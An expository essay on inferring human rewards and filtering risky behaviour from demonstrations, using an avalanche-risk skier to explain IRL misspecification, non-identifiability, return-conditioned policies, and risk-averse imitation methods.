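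The limit can still be too loose to help with the skier who underestimates avalanches. She skis the slope 82% of the time if r is 4 and 99.6% of the time if it is 12, so at the high end her choices hardly depend on r. If r can be anything from 4 to 12, c is only about 0.001. The limit then allows a squared error of several hundred, but even the worst guess in that range has a squared error of only 64. For false beliefs, Hong and colleagues also give a limit on the divergence itself, which grows with the largest possible reward or penalty and so is loosest when the penalty is death.

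In experiments by Hong and colleagues, small errors in the model of the human led to small errors in the inferred reward. They simulated false beliefs and short-sightedness in grid worlds, and false beliefs and unfinished learning in the video game Lunar Lander. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching a landing pad off to one side. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate these players and used it as the true human behaviour. The learner's estimate of the pad's position improved as they moved its model of the human from near-perfect play towards this policy.

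This is better evidence than simulated errors alone, because the mistakes came from people and the researchers knew the true goal. But the learner had to find only one number, the position of the pad. A skier's reward involves at least enjoyment, danger and other people's opinions, and different combinations of these may explain the same descent.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic, finding that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward fits the data best, which is usually false, and leave open whether strong log-concavity normally holds.

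Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by the distance between the true reward and the inferred one. Suppose a steep run is worth 0.01 more than a gentle one after allowing for the danger, but the learner infers that it is worth 0.01 less. The distance is only 0.02, but the learner chooses the wrong run. If the true difference is 1 and the learner infers 100, the distance is 99, but the learner still chooses the right run. They therefore use a measure that is zero only when two rewards rank all possible policies in the same order.

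An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), sought the exact conditions under which each standard model tolerates errors. According to Schwarzer and colleagues' summary, a learner that assumes noisy rationality finds the right policies only if people take the best action more often than any other. This condition fails for the slope that 70 out of 100 skiers wrongly choose to ski, so more data would only increase the learner's confidence in the wrong answer.

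The two sides partly answer different questions. Hong and colleagues show that inference can be stable when there are few unknowns and behaviour responds clearly to the reward. Skalse and Abate ask what holds for every reward a person might have. Their pessimistic result seems more relevant to avalanche decisions, because the choice on many slopes is close enough that a small error in the inferred reward reverses it.

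How much this matters also depends on what the learner is for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a learner that only has to imitate someone can use an incorrect reward if it helps with the imitation. A machine meant to correct a skier's mistakes, however, needs to know what the skier really wants.

### Dangers that people fail to notice

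People may also take a risk because they did not notice it. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) model a driver who attends to only some of the objects on the road. The driver weighs the benefit of attending to an object against the mental effort it takes, but may also have a habit of ignoring certain things. For example, someone who learned to drive in southern California may not look out for ice.

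In Banerjee and colleagues' simplified driving world, ice makes the car slip sideways 40% of the time. A driver with a moderate habit of ignoring ice drives over one patch but avoids another, while a driver with a strong habit drives over both and risks hitting parked cars. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning has to attribute this behaviour to rewards. They let the method add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust the amount of random error, but it still could not reproduce the simulated driver's behaviour. The driver crossed two patches about equally often, while the fitted policy mainly crossed the first and sometimes failed to reach its destination.

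Their own method keeps the true reward fixed and estimates the habits of attention. In tests with 1,000 simulated drivers, it estimated the habits of ignoring ice and traffic cones well, but the habit of ignoring parked cars less accurately. Hitting a parked car lowers the reward so much that the simulated drivers usually paid attention to parked cars whatever their habits, and their behaviour therefore revealed little about those habits. A habit of overlooking avalanche paths might be hard to estimate for the same reason.

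Banerjee and colleagues then used ten traffic scenes from Waymo's public driving data, including motorway merges and lane changes. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths, while a policy trained by reinforcement learning drove the car being studied, with some vehicles hidden from it. The method reliably recovered three habits of attention for 215 simulated drivers, such as how much a driver attends to vehicles on a collision course. It needed about 12 minutes of driving from each driver. The errors were simulated, and the team says the next step is to test the method on human behaviour.

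A model of attention would suit Sharaf's account of the Castle Peak avalanche, in which the guides did not recognise the avalanche path. A learner that assumed they had seen it would infer from the bunched-up group that the guides put little value on spacing people out. A learner that allowed for missed hazards could infer that the guides wanted to keep people safe, and would space the group out. But Banerjee and colleagues assume that drivers decide at the start what to attend to and never change. The guides had spaced their clients out earlier that day, so a model of their mistake would need to let attention shift during the trip.

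## Telling a taste for danger from a misjudgement of it

A learner may be unable to tell which error a skier made, or whether she made one at all. Suppose a skier values a descent at 1 and her own death at −1,000, and she skis it even though the true risk of dying is 1 in 500. Her expected loss from the danger is 2, which is more than the descent is worth to her.

She may be going for status. In that case she knows the risk, but friends are watching and being seen adds 1.5, so going is worth 1 + 1.5 − 2 = 0.5. Or she may have misjudged the snow. Then being seen adds nothing, but she believes the risk is 1 in 2,000, so going seems to her to be worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

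The recordings are identical, and more of them would not help. A noisily rational skier responds to the difference in value as she sees it, which is 0.5 under both explanations. With β = 2, she skis 73% of the time either way, so ten thousand watched descents can't separate the two. Mixtures fit just as well. Any status value s and believed risk q will do if

1 + s − 1,000q = 0.5

as with a status value of 0.75 and a believed risk of 1 in 800.

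The two explanations lead to different behaviour when a machine plans with the inferred reward and the true risk. A machine that has inferred a wish for status skis when there is an audience, while one that has inferred a misjudgement turns back because the net value of skiing is 1 − 2 = −1.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this ambiguity is general. They describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, the process that turns the reward into a policy, including any biases. The learner can observe only the resulting policy, π = p(R). Any reward is compatible with that policy, because the planner could be one that ignores the reward and always outputs π. The skier's behaviour therefore fits any reward, even one for dying in an avalanche. Further observation can't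 help, because the proof already assumes that the learner knows her policy in every situation.

When several explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that several absurd explanations are short. The skier might want nothing and carry out a fixed policy. Or she might get a reward of 1 for taking exactly the actions she takes, which makes all her behaviour perfectly rational. Every explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, so none can be much shorter than the policy, and these absurd ones add only a few instructions to it. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart of about the same length, in which every reward changes sign and the planner pursues the opposite of the rewards it is given.

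An explanation that is close to the shortest can still be far less probable than the shortest. If each extra bit of program halves an explanation's prior probability, one that is 20 bits longer is about a million times less probable. A sensible explanation could therefore still be the most probable if it were the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is much longer, because it would have to specify the exact strength of every human bias, including, for example, why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine.

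Even if the conjecture is false, preferring the simpler explanation hardly helps us choose between the two in the skiing example. Both are sensible, and each adds just one number to a model of an ordinary skier.

### What modest assumptions can do

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable planning, and that it can't get these assumptions from observation alone. People often agree about one another's motives, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

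Shah and colleagues tried to keep such assumptions modest. They assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That alone would not rule out the mirror image, but they also assume either that the person plans near-optimally or that some of the rewards are known. They describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. Most observers would conclude that the student underestimated the work, not that the student enjoys losing sleep over missed deadlines.

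Assuming that people are close to optimal rules out the explanation that the skier wants an avalanche, but not that she wants status or that she misjudges the danger. If anything, the assumption favours status, because a skier who wants to be admired makes no mistake, while one who misjudges the snow loses 1 in expected value each time she goes. A learner that selects the explanation with the fewest errors will therefore tend to interpret errors as preferences.

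### Observations that separate the explanations

The table shows what the skier would do in other conditions, with her own estimate of the value of going in brackets. It includes a skier who judges the danger correctly but minds dying only a quarter as much.

| Explanation | Watched | Alone | Watched, and convinced of the true risk | Risk she states at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being seen adds 1.5 | Skis (0.5) | Turns back (−1) | Skis (0.5) | 1 in 500 |
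| Believes the risk is 1 in 2,000 | Skis (0.5) | Skis (0.5) | Turns back (−1) | 1 in 2,000 |
| Half of each | Skis (0.5) | Turns back (−0.25) | Turns back (−0.25) | 1 in 800 |
| Values death at −250 | Skis (0.5) | Skis (0.5) | Skis (0.5) | 1 in 500 |

A few observations can be enough to distinguish a desire for status from a misjudgement of risk. With β = 2, a skier who wants status skis 12% of the time when alone, while one who misjudges the risk skis 73% of the time. Two solo descents therefore favour misjudgement over status by about 38 to 1.

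But skiing with friends can also change how dangerous a skier thinks the slope is. If she takes their presence as a sign of safety, she might put the risk at 1 in 2,000 with them and 1 in 500 without them. She would then make the same choices as the status-seeker, both with friends and alone. Skiing alone also means no one is there to dig her out, and a skier who posts her track afterwards still has an audience. A better test would keep the same party on the slope and vary only whether friends at home will see the track.

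Telling the skier the true risk works as a test only if she believes it. She turns back once her estimate rises above 1 in 1,000, so she has to give the new figure more than a third of the weight when she averages it with her old estimate. A misinformed skier who distrusts the figure would keep skiing and look like a status-seeker. Researchers should therefore ask for her estimate again after telling her. They would also need a trustworthy figure, and avalanche deaths are too rare to provide one for a single slope.

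Stated estimates of danger can also mislead. Few people have a feel for the difference between 1 in 500 and 1 in 2,000, and someone who skis for admiration may play down the danger to justify herself. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, answering a question is another action, and any reward is compatible with it given a suitable planner. The answer is evidence of belief only if the learner assumes that people usually try to say what they think. They make the same point about Alice, a poker player who calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and expect to win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose. Watching her play when she knows his cards would help, but the observer would still need assumptions about people.

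### What economists recover when they know the beliefs

Economists have a similar problem when they predict how people will respond to a tax that no government has tried. One method they use is dynamic discrete choice, which infers preferences and beliefs from a series of decisions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys this method and its machine-learning counterpart, and shows that their mathematics is closely related. In both, choices reveal only differences in value, such as the watched skier's 0.5, which a taste for danger and a misjudgement of it would both produce.

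To separate taste from belief, economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. Under this assumption the skier knows the risk, so we would conclude, before collecting any data, that the missing 1.5 is something she enjoys. Rawat and Rust warn that methods which learn directly from recorded outcomes, without modelling beliefs, implicitly make the same assumption.

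When the reward is known, an observer can instead infer people's beliefs from their choices. Rawat and Rust cite work by Anderson, Rosen and colleagues on professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game. Given that goal, the researchers inferred from the direction of the serves what the players believed about their chances, and they attribute the players' poor choices to distorted beliefs. Skiing has no score that would establish the skier's goal in this way.

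If economists know the beliefs instead, they can recover the rewards, provided they also know how much the person values the future and what one action, the anchor, is worth in every situation. They could get the beliefs from a reliable measurement. Suppose turning back is worth 0, death is worth −1,000, and going is worth 0.5 after subtracting the expected loss from death. If the skier puts the risk at 1 in 2,000, that expected loss is 0.5, so the reward for going is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and none of it comes from status. If she puts the risk at 1 in 500, the expected loss is 2 and the reward is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. Economists can then use her choices when alone to work out how much of that reward depends on an audience.

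A wrong anchor can fit the data perfectly and still give wrong predictions. Perhaps being watched adds nothing to the descent but makes turning back embarrassing, which lowers its value by 1.5. Skiing is then worth −1 and turning back −1.5, so the difference is still 0.5. If the skier can also choose a gentle, safe run worth 0.3, which nobody would be embarrassed to take, one who enjoys admiration still takes the steep run, because 0.5 is more than 0.3, but one who fears embarrassment takes the gentle run, because 0.3 is more than −1.

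Observing people under different conditions also helps. Rawat and Rust report a proof that two environments with sufficiently different probabilities determine the rewards up to a constant. But this assumes that the learner knows what the person believes in each environment. A skier who always thinks the risk is a quarter of its true size will behave the same on every slope as one who judges it correctly and values death at −250. Varying the danger can't distinguish this misjudgement from a weaker fear of death, so researchers have to measure the skier's beliefs or change them.

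### Bounds in place of a single answer

A learner can make some predictions without knowing which explanation is right. If better snow adds 0.2 to the value of the descent, the watched skier values going at 0.7 under both explanations. When the explanations imply different values, the learner can still look for choices that are right under all of them. Suppose the learner is sure about the values of 1 and −1,000, and knows that status is worth between 0 and 1.5. Friends are watching the skier on a similar slope, and this time she knows the true risk. Whichever mixture of status and misjudgement explains her earlier descent, she should ski if the risk is below 1 in 1,000 and turn back if it is above 1 in 400, so the explanation matters only for risks between those two figures.

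Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out such bounds for AI systems in new environments. They assume that the system maximises expected utility according to an internal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the system's decisions in the training environment. Different internal models can meet this second assumption and still make different predictions when the environment changes.

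In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here A and B, and is then used on patients whose blood pressure another drug holds at a level z. If each outcome is either good or bad, an observer can be sure that the AI will prefer A only when

P(z and a good outcome with A) + P(z and a bad outcome with B) > 1

The condition is strict because the observer has to allow for the worst case. For patients whose blood pressure was not z, the AI might believe that if it had been z, A would always have failed and B would always have worked. In the example, only 40% of patients had blood pressure z, so the sum can't exceed 0.8 and the observer can't rule out either treatment. Data from several environments tighten the bounds. But if the observer knows only that something has changed, no behaviour in training is enough to rule anything out.

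Skiers can violate both assumptions behind these bounds. A skier may have a wrong model because they underestimate avalanches, or may want admiration, a goal the observer may not have recorded. Bellot and colleagues find that a slightly wrong model weakens the bounds only to a limited extent. On a scale from −1 to 1, the AI's preference for one treatment was at least −0.4 when its model was right, and at least −0.55 when the model's probabilities could be off by up to 0.1. An unknown goal weakens the bounds much more. If the observer can assume nothing about how the real goal relates to the recorded one, the bound falls to −1 and behaviour in a new environment could be anything.

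### Whether skiing for status is a mistake

Suppose further tests show that the skier does take the risk for status. She knows the odds and wants to be admired, so she has no bias to correct, and a learner that infers her reward correctly will include this desire for admiration in the machine's reward.

There is a good case for respecting people's wish to be admired. People give up money, time and comfort for admiration, and few would call a musician's wish for applause an error. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss a similar question about attitudes to risk. If caution is only a strategy for getting what someone wants, an adviser may replace it with a better one. But some people care about the risk itself. In their example, an adviser makes an extremely risky bet with a cautious client's retirement savings and wins. The client ends up with slightly more money, but if she dislikes having her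 savings put at risk, she has still lost something she cared about. People who want admiration for its own sake could object in the same way to a machine that ignored this wish, since overriding it for their own good without their consent would be paternalistic.

The skier might still reject the wish on reflection. She may, for instance, be making a factual mistake about her friends rather than the snow, by overestimating how much they will admire her. If they barely notice and their admiration is really worth 0.5, going is worth 1 + 0.5 − 2 = −0.5.

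Status is also relative, so people who compete for it can all end up worse off. Suppose two friends face the slope, and skiing it is worth −1 to each of them apart from status. If only one skis it, she gains 1.5 in status and the other loses 1.5. If both ski or both stay back, neither's status changes. Each friend does better by skiing whatever the other does. She gets 0.5 instead of 0 if the other stays back, and −1 instead of −1.5 if the other skis. Both therefore ski and end up with −1 each, although they would have had 0 if both had stayed back. Neither has reasoned badly, but both would have good reason to accept a rule that kept them off the slope. In the survey by Mannberg and colleagues, far more people would accept the steep run than preferred it, which fits this picture but doesn't show what they would want on reflection.

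Reflection is not a very stable guide, however. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument, and the order of the questions affected what they said about their values. At home in July, a skier may disown her wish for admiration, then endorse it at the top of the slope in February, and it is not obvious which answer a designer should use. A designer who discards the skier's wish for admiration because it looks foolish could discard her love of steep snow for the same reason.

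### When the machine acts for other people

Whether or not the wish to be admired is a mistake in people, there is a separate reason not to build it into a machine that acts for others. Suppose a guide leads six clients down the slope, and being seen adds 1.5 for the guide alone. Going is then worth 1 − 2 + 1.5 = 0.5 to the guide, but 7 × (1 − 2) + 1.5 = −5.5 to the whole party. A machine that learned its reward from this guide would expose its own clients to the same danger for admiration that none of them receives.

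Clatterbuck and colleagues cite the philosopher Lara Buchak, who argues that anyone choosing for several people, or for a person whose attitude to risk is unknown, should adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. A machine that followed this rule would not accept extra danger for the sake of an audience unless the people it served had asked it to.

The case is weaker when the machine serves one informed adult. A skier might tell a route planner that she wants a line that will impress her friends and accepts a 1 in 500 risk. The planner could follow her instruction within limits set by its developers, without applying it to the next client. Clatterbuck and colleagues call this design "deference with guardrails". A policy cloned from recordings of people who ski for status would take the risk for every client, whether or not they asked for it.

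Leaving status out also reduces what has to be inferred from the skier's behaviour. A machine that uses the true risk and gives no weight to admiration will turn back whether she wanted status, misjudged the snow or did some of both, because the descent itself is worth 1 − 2 = −1 in every case. But the machine's choice still depends on how much she minds dying. If she values death at −250, the descent is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the machine will ski it even with nobody watching.

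## Filtering risk-taking out of demonstrations

Engineers cannot tell from recordings alone why a skier took a risk, so they might instead try to remove the risky behaviour before training. The obvious filter keeps only the demonstrations that ended well. It works for frequent failures, such as a robot arm dropping a cup on every third attempt, but it removes few examples of a risky habit that rarely ends in disaster.

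Suppose a data set contains 1,000 risky descents, of which 1% end in an accident, and 1,000 cautious decisions to turn back at the top of the same slope. Filtering out the ten accidents leaves 990 risky descents, which make up 49.7% of the remaining data, down from 50%. For the filter to lower the risky share to 10%, 89% of the risky descents would have to end in an accident. The filter also removes the only evidence that the slope is dangerous, because everyone who skis it in the remaining recordings gets down safely.

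The result also depends on what engineers count as a good ending. If turning back counts as a failure because the skier never completed the run, the filter removes all 1,000 cautious recordings and keeps only risky ones. A milder rule is almost as bad. If engineers keep the half of the recordings in which skiers enjoyed the run most, they keep 990 risky recordings and ten cautious ones.

Judging people by their whole record works better than judging each demonstration separately, provided the risk is high enough that accidents are likely to appear in the record. A skier who takes a 1% risk of an accident 100 times has a 37% chance of avoiding one. If half the skiers do this and the other half never have accidents, keeping only skiers with clean records lowers the share of risk-takers from 50% to 27%. If the risk is 0.1% each time, the share falls only to 47.5%.

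Graders can also judge demonstrations by how people behaved instead of by the outcome, as Tesla's graders do with driving clips. This removes only the risks that the graders recognise.

### Policies that imitate lucky gambles

Some methods keep every recording and use the outcome as a label. A return-conditioned policy learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the situation and the return that followed. The Decision Transformer, introduced in 2021, is a popular example. Engineers then specify the return they want, and the policy outputs the actions that preceded such returns in the data.

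If a safe descent has a return of 1, an accident −1,000 and turning back 0, engineers might reasonably ask for a return of 1. The policy would then ski every time, because every recording with that return is a descent. But the average return from skiing is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −9.01

which is far worse than turning back.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that no amount of data corrects this fault. Its simplest example has one safe action, which always pays 1, and two gambles. One gamble pays 1 half the time, but its losses are large enough that it averages −2.5. The recorded player picks among the three actions at random, so a third of the recordings with a return of 1 come from that gamble. A policy that aims for a return of 1 therefore takes that gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17.

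In the paper's experiments, the Decision Transformer averaged about zero on this task at best, although the safe action always earns 1. It won 57% of games in a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random. Increasing the data twentyfold, to five million steps, did not help.

They prove that a policy of this kind can reliably achieve the result it aims for only if knowing the result reveals nothing extra about chance events along the way. Survival doesn't meet this condition, because the chance of an avalanche accident is 1% before a descent but zero among descents that ended well.

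One remedy, ESPER, sorts the recordings into groups that reflect what the player did rather than how lucky they were. One network assigns the groups, and another predicts what happens next in each recording. Training penalises the first network whenever its groups make that prediction easier. Each recording then gets its group's average return as its label, and the policy learns from these labels. ESPER always chose the safe action in the gambling task and won 81% of games of 2048. A strong method that estimates the value of each action instead of imitating also solved the gambling task, and it won 70% of games of 2048.

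On the ski slope, lucky and unlucky descents would all get a label of −9.01, and a policy aiming for the highest label would turn back. This works only if the accidents stay in the data. If the obvious filter removes them, the risky group averages 1 and skiing looks best again. Paster and colleagues add that ESPER can fail when a network cannot learn to predict the environment well, and that its results can vary with the training settings.

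Engineers could also label each decision using only what was known beforehand, such as the steepness of the slope and the avalanche forecast, so that luck cannot affect the label. The models built from accident records and GPS tracks could supply these labels.

### Weighting people and ranking their demonstrations

If some demonstrators are better than others, a learner can try to work out whom to trust. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, train a policy and estimate each person's skill at the same time, using only the record of who did what. They assume that a person with expertise ρ, a number between 0 and 1, chooses among N actions with probability

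P(a|s) = ρπ*(a|s) + (1 − ρ)/N

where π* is the ideal policy. Someone with ρ = 1 follows it exactly, and someone with ρ = 0 acts at random. Training finds the policy and the expertise levels that together make the recorded actions most probable, so people who seem erratic have less influence.

In a simulated world with obstacles, where only one of ten demonstrators was competent, the new method scored 0.91 out of a possible 1, and plain cloning scored 0.18. The gains were smaller with real people. Six people operated a robot arm to place a square nut on a rod. Across seven combinations of better and worse operators, the new method succeeded 66.4% of the time on average, against 61.6% for the best competing imitation method. When trained on demonstrations from all six people, both methods succeeded 78.0% of the time.

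The method treats every error as random, so it cannot correct a mistake that everyone makes. Beliaev and colleagues prove that it learns something different from plain cloning only if the demonstrators differ. Even then, it may give the most weight to the wrong people. If 90 people ski a dangerous slope 90% of the time and ten others ski it 10% of the time, the best fit to the data from this slope is that skiing is the ideal action and the ten cautious people are choosing at random. The method would then give no weight to the choices of those ten, who are the only people worth copying.

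Another option is to have someone rank the demonstrations. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman et al., 2020) presents Bayesian REX, a method that infers a reward function from such rankings. It assumes that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually rank the demonstration with the higher total reward first. Many reward functions usually fit the same rankings, so the method samples many of them instead of choosing one.

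A policy trained with ranked demonstrations can far outperform its demonstrators, because the rankings indicate which differences between demonstrations are improvements. Brown and colleagues used 12 ranked demonstrations for each of five Atari games. Policies trained on the average of the rewards inferred from these rankings beat the best demonstration in every game. In Breakout they scored 391 on average, while the best demonstration scored 32.

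Brown and colleagues also used the sample of reward functions to estimate risk. They calculated each policy's expected reward under every function in the sample and used the 5th percentile as a cautious estimate. They tested this on four ways a person played the racing game Enduro.

| Human demonstration | Average predicted reward | 5th percentile | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays well | 246.7 | −113.2 | 177 |
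| Alternates between passing cars and slowing down | 230.0 | −130.4 | 44 |
| Stays beside the last car | 190.8 | −160.6 | 0 |
| Rams other cars at speed | 148.4 | −214.3 | 0 |

The last two drivers get the same score in the game, but the method rates the one who rams cars as much riskier. Average predicted reward ranks all four drivers in the same order as the risk estimate does, so the risk estimate adds little here. It was more useful in the shooting game Beam Rider, where a policy that did nothing had the highest average predicted reward of any policy tested. The 5th percentile of that policy's predicted reward was −1,557, a clear sign of risk, and its true score was zero.

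"Risk" here means uncertainty about what the person who ranked the demonstrations wanted, not the chance of a crash. If every reward function in the sample favours a deadly descent, the method rates that descent as safe. In the Atari experiments, the rankings used to infer the rewards came from the true game scores. Mountain descents have no equivalent score, and if most people rank a bold descent above turning back, the inferred reward will favour the descent too.

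### Planning for the worst outcomes

A policy can also learn to avoid very bad outcomes, even if they are rare. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of a chosen share of the worst outcomes. On the slope with a 1% accident rate, the worst 5% of outcomes consist of the accidents and some safe descents, so the CVaR is

(0.01 × (−1,000) + 0.04 × 1) / 0.05 = −199.2

The 5th percentile, also called value at risk, is 1, because more than 95% of descents end well. A policy judged by the 5th percentile could therefore ignore the avalanche.

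In *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018) added CVaR to a method that trains a policy until a second network can no longer distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's. Their policy minimises its average cost while keeping its CVaR no worse than the demonstrator's. They prove this constraint is necessary, because two policies can behave almost identically overall and still differ greatly in their worst outcomes. When CVaR covers the worst 5%, the difference in CVaR can be 20 times the difference in behaviour.

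The tests used four simulated control tasks with added randomness, and the demonstrators were computer programs. In one task, a cart had to keep a pole balanced. The demonstrator averaged 294 points in its worst 30% of attempts, compared with 208 for the new method and 109 for ordinary adversarial imitation. In another, which required swinging up a pendulum, none of the methods came close to the demonstrator.

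This method would still produce a reckless policy if the demonstrators were reckless, because the policy only has to do as well as they did. If guides die on one trip in 1,000, a policy with the same death rate meets the condition. Lacotte and colleagues leave it to future work to make the learner more cautious than its demonstrator.

Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, apply CVaR to a different kind of uncertainty. Their method, PG-BROIL, starts from a sample of reward functions that could explain the demonstrations, and maximises

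λ × average performance + (1 − λ) × CVaR

Both terms cover the range of possible reward functions, and a smaller λ makes the policy more cautious.

PG-BROIL can help when it is unclear whether a skier wanted status or misjudged the snow. In the earlier example with an audience, skiing was worth 0.5 if status counted and −1 if it did not. If the learner assigns 90% probability to status counting, skiing is worth 0.35 on average, so an ordinary planner skis. With λ = 0.5 and CVaR covering the worst 10%, skiing scores 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.325, so PG-BROIL turns back.

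In one experiment, a simulated robot had to collect rubbish without entering a grey border area. It learned from only three pairs of ranked demonstrations, which left its goal ambiguous. PG-BROIL collected 8.4 pieces on average and spent 0.1 steps in the border area. Behavioural cloning, which received only the better demonstration of each pair, collected 3.4 pieces and spent 2.7 steps there. Javed and colleagues report PG-BROIL's results at the value of λ that worked best, which somewhat favours their method. In another experiment, a simulated arm sometimes had to reach past a region that no demonstration had entered. PG-BROIL spent 1.7 steps in this region, compared with 13.5 for a planner that used the average reward. PG-BROIL also spent slightly longer at the target.

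PG-BROIL guards against uncertainty about what people want, but it averages over chance outcomes, including accidents. If every reward function in its sample gives too little weight to death, the resulting policy will take too much risk. Lacotte and colleagues' method limits the risk from bad luck but doesn't account for uncertainty about the goal. A skiing policy would need both kinds of protection.

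### Giving biased ratings less weight

A recent method from language-model research tries to find the biased judgements themselves. To do so, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, published in May 2026, sets the consistency parameter β separately for each comparison that people make between two of a model's answers:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

Here D is another language model's estimate of the probability that the person's choice reflects a bias. The threshold θ sets where ratings begin to lose influence, and k sets how abruptly this happens.

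For example, if θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of about 0.95 and one with D = 0.8 gets about 0.05, so one sound rating outweighs three biased ones. If the judge can barely distinguish them, with D at 0.45 and 0.55, β is 0.62 and 0.38, and the three biased ratings together outweigh the sound one.

The researchers tested the method on about 30,000 questions designed to provoke 29 kinds of bias, such as anchoring. They simulated biased raters by marking the biased answer as preferred in three out of four comparisons. Before training, a small open model, Mistral 7B, answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly. Training with the new method raised this to 67.6%, while training with a fixed β lowered it to about 1.8%.

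When biased and sound ratings were equally common, the model trained with a fixed β was right 47.9% of the time and the one trained with the new method 82.7%. With five biased ratings for every sound one, the figures fell to 1.8% and 53.5%. The 1.8% is clear evidence that raters can pass on a bias and that training can strengthen it, since the biased answer won 75% of the comparisons but the fixed-β model almost never gave the correct one.

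The benefit depended on whether the judge could recognise the bias. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, the new method scored over 80 percentage points higher than training with a fixed β. For the four kinds where its accuracy was below 55%, the difference was at most one point. The judge also needed correction, so the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find cases where it was systematically wrong, and reversed its scores there.

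To use this method on skiers, researchers would need at least a few decisions they knew to be right or wrong. The test questions had known answers, but the Galena run lists have none. The judge might also share the raters' bias. If both treat old tracks as a sign of safety, the judge will give a low D to the ratings that should lose influence.

Filtering can make the demonstrations riskier overall if the graders are biased toward risk. If graders approve 80% of the risky descents and 60% of the cautious decisions, the risky share of the demonstrations rises from 50% to 57%.

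### Recoveries, corrections and simulated accidents

Even a filter that identifies every risky demonstration correctly can remove useful data. For example, a skier who made the mistake of descending a dangerous slope may notice cracks in the snow and ski quickly to a ridge. If engineers delete the whole recording, they also delete a good demonstration of how to escape, and a policy that reaches a similar slope through its own error has no example to follow.

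Deleting risky descents also does not teach a policy to turn back. If the recordings omit people who turned back, the filtered data contain only gentle runs. A policy trained on these data then has only examples of skiing to imitate when it reaches the top of a steep slope.

Engineers can avoid the first problem by filtering decisions instead of whole recordings. They could give each recorded action a weight w and train the policy to maximise

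Σ w log π(a|s)

with w = 0 for the decision to enter the slope and w = 1 for the escape. Somebody still has to identify the bad decision, and the policy still needs examples of turning back.

An expert who corrects the learner during its own runs, as in DAgger, can supply both kinds of example. Brown and colleagues describe variants of DAgger that hand control to the demonstrator when the learner seems likely to act very differently from how the demonstrator would. But Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, point out that such methods need an available expert or repeated simulator runs, which is often too expensive or impossible for safety-critical systems. They also list adding disturbances while people demonstrate, so that the recordings include more recoveries.

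Their own method trains a policy to avoid errors that would grow, and adds a controller that counteracts disturbances and errors in the model of the system. This should keep a machine closer to the expert's behavior, so it would also preserve the expert's habits. Javed and colleagues similarly note that the safer variants of DAgger eventually converge on the demonstrator's policy.

Training for the worst outcomes has a different weakness because those outcomes are scarce in the data. Lacotte and colleagues explain that their method needs more demonstrations than ordinary imitation because only the worst share of recordings helps to estimate the worst outcomes. They used 100 demonstrations and looked at the worst 30%. The worst 1% would have been a single recording. If 1 descent in 1,000 on a slope ends in an accident, there is about a 90% chance that 100 recorded descents include no accidents.

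One response is to treat unfamiliar things as possibly dangerous. In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021), a person drove a simulated robot almost entirely on asphalt, in an area without mud. A standard method learned that grass was bad but gave mud a neutral value of zero, so the robot preferred mud to grass. The paper's method considers 64 possible sets of values for the three types of terrain. It uses the average value for each type, or the lowest possible value if the uncertainty exceeds a limit. The uncertainty for mud was just below the limit, so the method used mud's average value, which was still lower than that of grass.

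In three tests, the robot using the standard method spent 31%, 17% and 90% of its time in mud. With the new method, it spent 6% or 21% of its time in mud in the first test, depending on what the researchers assumed about the terrain beforehand, and none in the other two. Its route in the second test was more than 60% longer than with the standard method.

For skiing, this kind of caution would help on slopes that nobody in the recordings had skied, but it could do harm on popular ones. The method assumes that people choose good terrain more often, so it would treat a dangerous slope as good if many people ski it.

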